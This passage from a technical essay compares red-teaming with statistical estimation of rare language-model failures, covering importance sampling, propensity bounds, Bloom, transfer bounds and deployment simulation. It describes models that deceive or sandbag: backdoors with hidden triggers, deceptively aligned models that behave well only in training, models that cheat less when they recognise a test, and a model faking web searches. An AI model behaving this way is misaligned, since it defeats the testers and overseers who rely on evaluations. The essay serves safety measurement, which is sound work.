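Even knowing Q(x) may not help if the attack finds unnatural prompts. If D picks tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular 20-token string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so a successful attack that needs this string adds almost nothing to p. Yang and colleagues warn that, in proposals over answers, unnatural hits can displace those the original model prefers, which is one cause of under-coverage.

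The condition is easier to meet when the user's prompt is fixed and only the answer varies. Dorman and colleagues suggest generating answers with the same model after adding a jailbreak to its prompt. The model can compute the probability of each answer with and without the jailbreak, and the ratio of the two is the importance weight. They also suggest letting a smaller, similar model write the answers. The large model then runs only once per answer, to compute the answer's probability, instead of once per token.

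### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed a method in 2025 that lies between red-teaming and estimation. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, the lab's propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used the bound to guide reinforcement learning agents that write realistic prompts. The agents found previously unknown failures in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, such as encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-looking prompts.

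A bound helps the search because an agent that earned a reward only when the tested model misbehaved would almost never earn one.

A standard way to obtain a lower bound on π(x) is to use a proposal Q that writes only hits. The average weight of its answers is at most π(x), and equals π(x) if Q covers every hit. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

log π(x) ≥ average of log w(y), with y drawn from Q

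Suppose half of the proposal's answers have weight 10⁻⁵, the other half have weight 10⁻⁷, and together they cover all the hits. Then π(x) is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the bound is lower, at 10⁻⁶. However, a few very large weights affect the bound much less than they affect an importance sampling estimate. If Q misses some of the hits, the bound is lower still but remains valid, apart from ordinary sampling error.

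A propensity bound is a lower bound on how often a particular prompt causes the behaviour, so a low value may only mean that the proposal was poor. The bound also does not measure how often users write such a prompt. If π(x) is 1% for a prompt that makes up one in a billion queries, that prompt adds 10⁻¹¹ to p.

The same limit applies to *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's later catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. Transluce searched for prompts that caused the behaviour, grouped similar ones, and sampled many new answers to measure its rate, which ranges from 1% to nearly 100%. These rates are values of π(x) for prompts that were selected because they worked. The search also found prompts whose answers the judge had wrongly flagged. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement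 of self-harm, and people had to review transcripts over several rounds to correct such errors.

In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says testers also need to know how likely the triggering contexts are in real use. They could measure this on user data or build simulated users to compare models.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate its specification. Categories make it easier than individual prompts do to estimate how often failures would occur in use, because a company could count how many of its logged queries fall into each one. If a category covers one query in 100,000 and the model fails on 5% of those, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure probability p. For this count to be accurate,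 the classifier that assigns queries to the category would need a false-positive rate well below one in 100,000.

### Bloom

Anthropic's Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs across automatically generated scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, including a user and a system prompt.
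3. It acts out each scenario with the tested model, playing the user and any tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues published rates for 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, based on three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour.

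The elicitation rate is a plain Monte Carlo estimate over scenarios that another model designed to provoke the behaviour. A rate of 20% means that about a fifth of such scenarios succeed. It doesn't measure how often users would see the behaviour in their own conversations. Gupta and colleagues say that a rate should always appear with the configuration that produced it. If the behaviour appears in none of 100 conversations, that puts the rate for these scenarios below 3%, so Bloom alone could not measure a probability of 10⁻⁶ even if its scenarios matched real use.

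Changing the model that plays the user can change the results a lot. One test used a model instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about six points above an unmodified model's with the other simulated users, but only about one point above with GPT-5 as the user.

The ranking of models is somewhat more stable. Gupta and colleagues measured its consistency with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every configuration gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In a test of whether models favour themselves when acting as judges, W was 0.66 when the number of examples varied and 0.63 when conversation length varied. It was only 0.38 when the evaluating model's reasoning effort varied, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always ranked as the least biased.

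*BLOOM-WILT* shows how much the result depends on the strength of the search. It keeps Bloom's scenarios but lets the simulated user learn from earlier attempts. It also shifts the tested model's token probabilities towards those of a copy with instructions to show the behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average judge score, as a percentage of the maximum, was:

| Search over the same 100 scenarios | Average score |
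|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of several conversations | 51.0% |
| Full *BLOOM-WILT* search | 100% |

The stronger search also changed which models looked safest.

*BLOOM-WILT* checks that the original model could plausibly have written the answers. Their tokens have a geometric mean probability of 40% under that model, compared with 27% for ordinary Bloom answers. But a 200-token answer with a mean of 40% has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰, and π(x) depends on the total probability of all harmful answers. A tester could estimate that total for a fixed conversation by weighting the shifted model's answers, since both models' token probabilities are available. The tester would have to use all the sampled answers, not only the highest-scoring ones. The tester would also have to drop the method's rule against tokens that are very unlikely under the original model,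 because it excludes every harmful answer that contains one.

### Access, cost and null results

| | Red-teaming | Rare-event estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's answers are enough, though some searches use gradients | Usually token probabilities, gradients or activations; RareTrap needs only answers |
| Cost | Can stop at the first failure | Has to continue until the estimate is precise enough, separately for most events |
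| Human insight | A good guess can replace millions of runs | Enters through the event, the input distribution and the score |
| Adaptive attackers | Imitates them, as far as the team's skill allows | Includes them only if the input distribution does |
| No failure found | This team found nothing with this budget | With n prompts from D, p is below 3/n at 95% confidence |

A red team's null result is more reassuring if the team would usually have found a real problem. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a test in which an AI agent had to find the hidden flaw in a deliberately modified model. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and the success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

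Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a flaw, and suppose the agents never raise false alarms. The chance falls only to 47% if a single agent finds nothing, and to 37% if the pooled agents find nothing. These figures also assume that the unknown flaw is as easy to find as the one in the test.

The 3/n rule holds no matter how well hidden a failure is, but when a splitting or importance sampling run produces an estimate of zero, the rule applies only to the prompts drawn directly from D.

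### A graded failure, a rare phrase and a hidden trigger

When the model gives a graded signal, red-teaming finds a failure much faster than estimation can measure its probability. In the six-slot model, suppose again that every trigger word raises the target logit. A red-teamer who redraws one random slot at a time, and undoes any change that lowers the logit, needs an average of about 140 runs to make the model fail. Splitting needs about 59,000 samples to estimate the failure probability with a 10% error. Combining the two approaches takes fewer runs than splitting alone. The failing prompt contains all six trigger words, so the red-teamer can now raise each word's sampling probability to 1/2 and estimate the failure probability with the same accuracy in another 6,300 runs.

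A rare phrase that triggers the failure only when it is nearly complete gives a search much less guidance. Someone may still guess the phrase from the training data or a user's complaint, or a backdoor scanner may recover it. Once the phrase is known, a company can estimate its contribution to p from traffic logs. Suppose the phrase appears in 120 of a billion logged prompts, and the model fails on 108 of those 120. The phrase then adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to p, with a relative error of about 10%. This estimate takes a text search and 120 runs of the model, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need about a billion runs for the same accuracy.

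If the trigger gives no partial signal and leaves no other trace, both approaches amount to guessing, because there is no way to tell whether a search is getting closer. The red team finds no successful attacks, and the estimated probability is zero. Red-teamers have an advantage only if they have information from outside the model, for example from the poisoned documents or the person who planted them.

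### Attackers and priorities

The best argument for red-teaming is that a determined attacker searches for a prompt with a high π(x), then reuses or shares it, rather than drawing prompts at random. In the example with the scenes from a play, p = 10⁻⁷ means 100 failures a day among a billion prompts. A single attacker who sends 1,000 more prompts in the successful form causes another 600 failures, which makes the day's failure rate seven times as high. For a failure that must not happen even once, the developer needs to know whether an attacker can find a working prompt with a realistic budget. The developer cannot learn this from an average over ordinary users, nor from forecasts like those Jones and colleagues make for larger numbers of queries, unless those queries include the attacker's.

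*BLOOM-WILT* also argues that an example of a failure is more useful to developers than its probability, because they can study the transcript to find the cause or use it to train the model or a monitor. This argument is convincing for a developer who has already decided to fix the failure, but examples alone don't show which failures to fix first.

A count of the failures a red team finds cannot rank risks, because it mostly reflects where the team looked and how easily one discovery led to another. Suppose a red team finds 40 prompts that cause one failure, all in an obscure encoding, and two ordinary medical questions that cause another. Suppose also that a query drawn from D has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of being an encoded prompt that causes the first failure and a 10⁻⁶ chance of being a medical question that causes the second. At a billion queries a day, the first failure happens once every 100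 days and the second 1,000 times a day. A team that ranked the failures by number of prompts found would fix the first one first, which would be a mistake unless the encoded prompts did far more harm or attracted attackers.

Counts are also poor evidence that a fix has worked. If a new filter blocks half of the red team's attacks, the success rate falls by half, but p may not change. An estimate of p under a fixed distribution would show whether ordinary users are safer, though not whether attackers would get around the filter.

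### Lowering the probability by training

A developer could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure. Wu and Hilton explain that, with importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training on the failing inputs that the search finds. If π(x) changes smoothly with the model's parameters, the gradient of p is

∇p = average of w(x)·∇π(x), with x drawn from Q

Only prompts whose failure probability can change contribute to this average, so the developer has to find them first, as a red team does.

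Ordinary adversarial training usually weights every successful attack equally, whereas minimising p weights each prompt by its probability under D. Minimising p would therefore almost ignore a working jailbreak that contains a random 20-token string. This is sensible for reducing accidents among ordinary users, but not for defending against attackers. Wu and Hilton also note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

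For a fixed prompt, the equivalent formula is

∇log π(x) = average of ∇log P(y), taken over hits y as the model produces them

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty making rare bad answers rarer, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples that answer. If the probability of a bad answer, π(x), has fallen to 10⁻⁶ and each training step uses 1,000 answers, the model produces a bad answer only once in about 1,000 steps.

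Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model as a proposal for bad answers while the main model is learning. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the proposal approximates

P(y)·exp(−βr(y)), divided by a normalising constant

A larger β concentrates the target distribution more strongly on low-reward answers. Each training step raises the expected reward as usual, but it also draws answers from the proposal, reweights them, and lowers their probability. By the same reasoning as in the formula above, this extra term reduces the logarithm of the average of exp(−βr(y)), which is a smoothed version of the failure probability. Zhao and colleagues train the proposal to cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible, because the training would miss any kind it leaves out.

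One experiment illustrated RePULSe with DistilGPT2, a very small model, which had to continue "This man is a" with up to two tokens. The target event was an answer containing a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. The answers were short enough to calculate its probability exactly. Two standard reinforcement learning methods lowered the probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to lower it and reached a much lower final level, with almost the same average reward. It did so with half as many updates, because half of its sampled answers came from the proposal.

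Activation extrapolation could make it possible to train against a failure even when nobody has found an input that causes it, which adversarial training can't do. The Alignment Research Center gives this as a reason to develop such methods even though importance sampling was more accurate in its tests. The closest existing technique is latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to a model's activations that cause bad output, then trains the model to resist them. According to the Center, this corresponds roughly to sampling from the model's real activations with Gaussian noise added. As with GA-AMLS, some of these activations may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so the technique may train the model against failures that could never happen.

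## From the test distribution to deployment

A failure probability depends on both the model and the input distribution, and a test distribution never exactly matches the one users produce. Suppose a backdoor fires on one string of five tokens. If the tester draws tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the string appears at a given position with probability (1/50,000)⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. A user who knows the string can type it every time. If that user sends it in 1,000 of the billion prompts a service receives in a day, and the backdoor always fires, the failure probability in deployment is at least 10⁻⁶. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, but the deployment figure is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the test figure.

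Less extreme choices of test distribution also affect the estimate. One of Eshra and colleagues' estimates fell by a factor of nearly 100 when they generated the prompts with a different small model. The jailbreak probabilities in the SCARCE experiments depended on an assumed share of attackers.

### The transfer bound

Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test and P′(x) its probability in deployment. If the model fails on x with the same probability π(x) in both settings, the failure probability in deployment is

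p′ = Σ P′(x)π(x) = Σ [P′(x)/P(x)] · P(x)π(x)

Suppose no prompt is more than r times likelier in deployment than in the test. The ratio in brackets is then at most r, and the rest of the sum is the test probability p, so

p′ ≤ r·p

For example, if a tester has shown that p is below 10⁻⁹, and r is 100, then p′ is below 10⁻⁷. A service with a billion queries a day should then expect fewer than 100 failures a day. To promise fewer than one a day, the tester would have to show that p is below 10⁻¹¹, which would take 300 billion failure-free runs of plain Monte Carlo.

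The deployment probability can reach this limit. In the six-slot model, suppose each trigger word has probability 1/5 in deployment instead of 1/10. A prompt with all six is then 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as in the test, and no other prompt's probability rises as much, so r is 64. The failure probability rises by the same factor, from 10⁻⁶ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Usually the prompts whose probability rises most are harmless, and the bound is higher than the actual failure probability.

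The tester seldom knows r, because it is a maximum over all possible prompts, including those that appear in neither the test nor the traffic logs. It can also be enormous even when the two distributions look similar. If every token in a prompt is 20% more likely in deployment than in the test, the whole prompt is about 1,500 times more likely at 40 tokens and 10⁷⁹ times more likely at 1,000. r is infinite if the test distribution excludes even one prompt that users might send, as any set of templates does.

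A weaker version of the bound tolerates some exceptions. Let q be the share of deployment traffic made up of prompts whose ratio exceeds r. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so

p′ ≤ r·p + q

This version of the bound is always finite, but it can't fall below q, however small p is. If one query in 1,000 is of a kind the test hardly covers, the bound is at least 10⁻³.

### A distribution wide enough for every input

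Wu and Hilton propose to deal with unknown deployment inputs by making the test distribution very wide. They have in mind a deceptively aligned model, which looks for clues about whether it is in training or in deployment and behaves well only in training. The tester would construct a distribution that gives nonzero probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. If any of those inputs would lead the model to do something catastrophic, p would be greater than zero, and a good enough estimator could detect this.

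Widening the distribution barely changes the probability of ordinary prompts. If a tester drew 99% of the prompts from traffic logs and 1% as random tokens, the logged prompts would lose only 1% of their probability. But the five-token string would appear at a given position with probability 3 × 10⁻²⁶, so a backdoor that always fires when the string appears would add about that much to p for each position where the string could stand. By contrast, the lowest probability at which researchers have checked an estimator on a language model is about 10⁻⁹.

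A wide distribution also contains many nonsense inputs, and a harmless model may respond to them oddly. Wu and Hilton therefore note that the target event must be a catastrophe so narrowly defined that no model could cause it by accident. "Writes something offensive" is too broad, because a harmless model might do that on one random string in a million, far too often for the estimate to reveal a backdoor with probability 10⁻²⁶. The proposal is suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how many failures a developer should expect next month.

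### The same request in other words

Real users also vary their wording, and small changes can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Grok-3 refused to rewrite the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They used their steered copy to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table shows two of the requests.

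| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The estimates for the rewrites are high enough to check by ordinary sampling, but of the six for the original wordings, only Qwen's 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ would probably produce a hit in 10,000 ordinary answers. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 answers without a hit show only that the probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the original probability were at that limit, Phi-4's increase on the second request would still be more than 600-fold. Its increase on the first could be as little as fivefold, rather than the 300-million-fold increase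 implied by the table.

Angell and colleagues also compared original and rewritten requests without using importance weights. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. This is strong evidence that wording matters, though some of the rewrites are milder requests. For example, a request for ways to beat up a neighbour without getting caught became a request for ways to "physically confront" the neighbour and avoid detection.

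An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the average over users. If people who want to spread xenophobia used the 25 rewrites equally often, the worst rewrite alone would make Phi-4's average failure probability at least 0.0076, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues set shifts in distribution aside. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and ask what changes when there are far more of them. A larger sample contains more extreme queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Their method extrapolates how these grow:

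1. Estimate the elicitation probability π(x) of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln π(x)), which rises with π(x).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

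The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three types as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S is approximately linear in the score when the score is high.

The exponent of π therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts π above 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of queries and above 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast π for the worst query is then about 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000, even though the original test would almost certainly have shown no failures with one answer per query.

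#### Forecast errors

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. Sampling enough answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so for most tests Jones and colleagues used the probability that the tested model assigns to one fixed harmful sentence, or to a key word in it, which they could compute in a single forward pass. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on up to 500,000. They also tried fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

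| Forecast | Average error with the Gumbel fit | Average error with the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest π among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with π above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude. The normal fit misjudges the tail, as Gaussian Logit Difference does.

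For the highest π, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the Gumbel forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from the normal fit.

The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 real answers per query and checked them for the key word. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But these failures were common enough to appear in a few hundred answers, so the test gives little information about rarer ones. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error there was about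 one order of magnitude.

None of these forecasts covers more than three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would cover six, using a line fitted to the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these scores vary from one test set to the next, and that a small set may not reach the part of the tail where the relationship is linear.

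The method also misses a backdoor with a rare trigger. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including it. When the trigger is absent, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The line then forecasts only how much worse the results from ordinary queries will get, so the forecast would be the same whether or not the model had the backdoor.

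#### Unseen queries without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with their own estimates of π(x), which count any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the share of queries with π(x) at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of queries are above the threshold, the probability that at least one of 100 new queries is above it is 63%. The researchers pooled all 7,725 paraphrases, measured F on a random 30%, and used it to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate at several thresholds.

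This test was easier than real deployment. A random 30% of the paraphrases almost certainly includes some versions of every request, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of familiar ones. The formula also uses the measured F directly, without a fitted tail, so F equals 1 above the highest π(x) in the evaluation set, and the predicted risk there is zero for any number of queries. With about 2,300 evaluation queries, the method can't predict anything that happens on fewer than one query in 2,300.

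### Replaying real traffic

A developer with a model already in use can draw test inputs from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a way to do this, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take de-identified conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and let the new model write the next answer. A grading model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. This is plain Monte Carlo, so nobody has to compute the probability of a prompt.

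They applied the method to successive GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates after release. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed ones. However, the simulation did better than simply assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories, and a statistical test planned in advance found no overall advantage.

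The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. They found that differences between the simulated and real software environments explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the change in users' conversations alone would have put the forecast off by at most about 2.5-fold in any category.

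That 2.5 measures how much the change in conversations altered the average rate of 20 known and fairly common misbehaviours. It is not an estimate of r, which depends on the single prompt whose probability grew most. The result suggests that ordinary users' conversations change too slowly between releases to make estimates of common failures unreliable. Even WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent traffic.

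#### Too few conversations for rare failures

Deployment simulation has the same limit as any plain Monte Carlo method. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance is about 10%). Their planned check for new kinds of misbehaviour had a detection threshold of about 0.003%, and a failure at that rate would happen about 30,000 times in a day with a billion queries.

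As a remedy, they suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likelier and correcting for the bias afterwards. This is importance sampling over logged prompts, and it avoids the usual difficulty with P(x) because the tester only needs to know each group's share of the log. Suppose a classifier marks 1% of a very large log as risky, and all failures, with an overall probability of 10⁻⁷, occur in that 1%. A million answers to risky prompts then contain about ten failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a million answers to prompts drawn from the whole log. Weighting each of the ten failures by 0.01 gives an estimate that is correct on average, with a relative standard error of about 32%. If the classifier misses the prompts that cause failures, the estimate will usually be too low, as with any poor proposal distribution.

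A fixed-prompt estimator could add resolution by measuring π(x) for each risky prompt, even when it is small. But neither technique can find a trigger that isn't in the log. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that new tools and abilities may create failures that old conversations don't bring out.

### Models that recognise tests

The transfer bound requires π(x) to be the same in the test and in deployment. This holds only if x includes the model's entire input, including the system prompt, the files it opens and the replies from its tools. If a clue appears only in tests, a test prompt containing it is therefore different from its deployment counterpart. If every test prompt contains such a clue, deployment prompts, which lack it, have probability zero under the test distribution, so r is infinite and the bound gives no information.

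Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000 when it sees no sign of a test, and never does so when it sees one. If 99% of the test prompts contain a sign, the failure probability in the test is 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the rate in a deployment without such signs. If every test prompt contains a sign, the failure probability in the test is zero. A better estimator would measure the test probability more precisely, but the gap between test and deployment would remain.

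Such signs are common. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was a test, it said yes for 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

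Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Correcting an estimator's result would require both.

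A small experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work was done in a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

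Models can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the Fable result, since the added line there also stated what the benchmark measured. A tester who doesn't know what a model believes a test is about can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

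Rare-event methods are especially prone to this problem because many of their prompts, such as RareTrap's token strings or the arithmetic templates, look artificial. Williams and colleagues found that exam-style questions were among the clues that revealed conventional evaluations as tests.

Replaying real conversations removes most of these clues. In deployment simulation, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the transcripts as tests, almost the same share as in real use. For agents, the developer must also simulate the tools, since an unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model write the tools' replies, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only network services. A judge that compared each simulated run with the real one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the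 time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

A realistic replay still covers only situations that have already occurred. Logs from 2026 contain no news from 2032, so the hypothetical model triggered by such news would behave normally in every replayed conversation, even if it did not detect that it was being tested.
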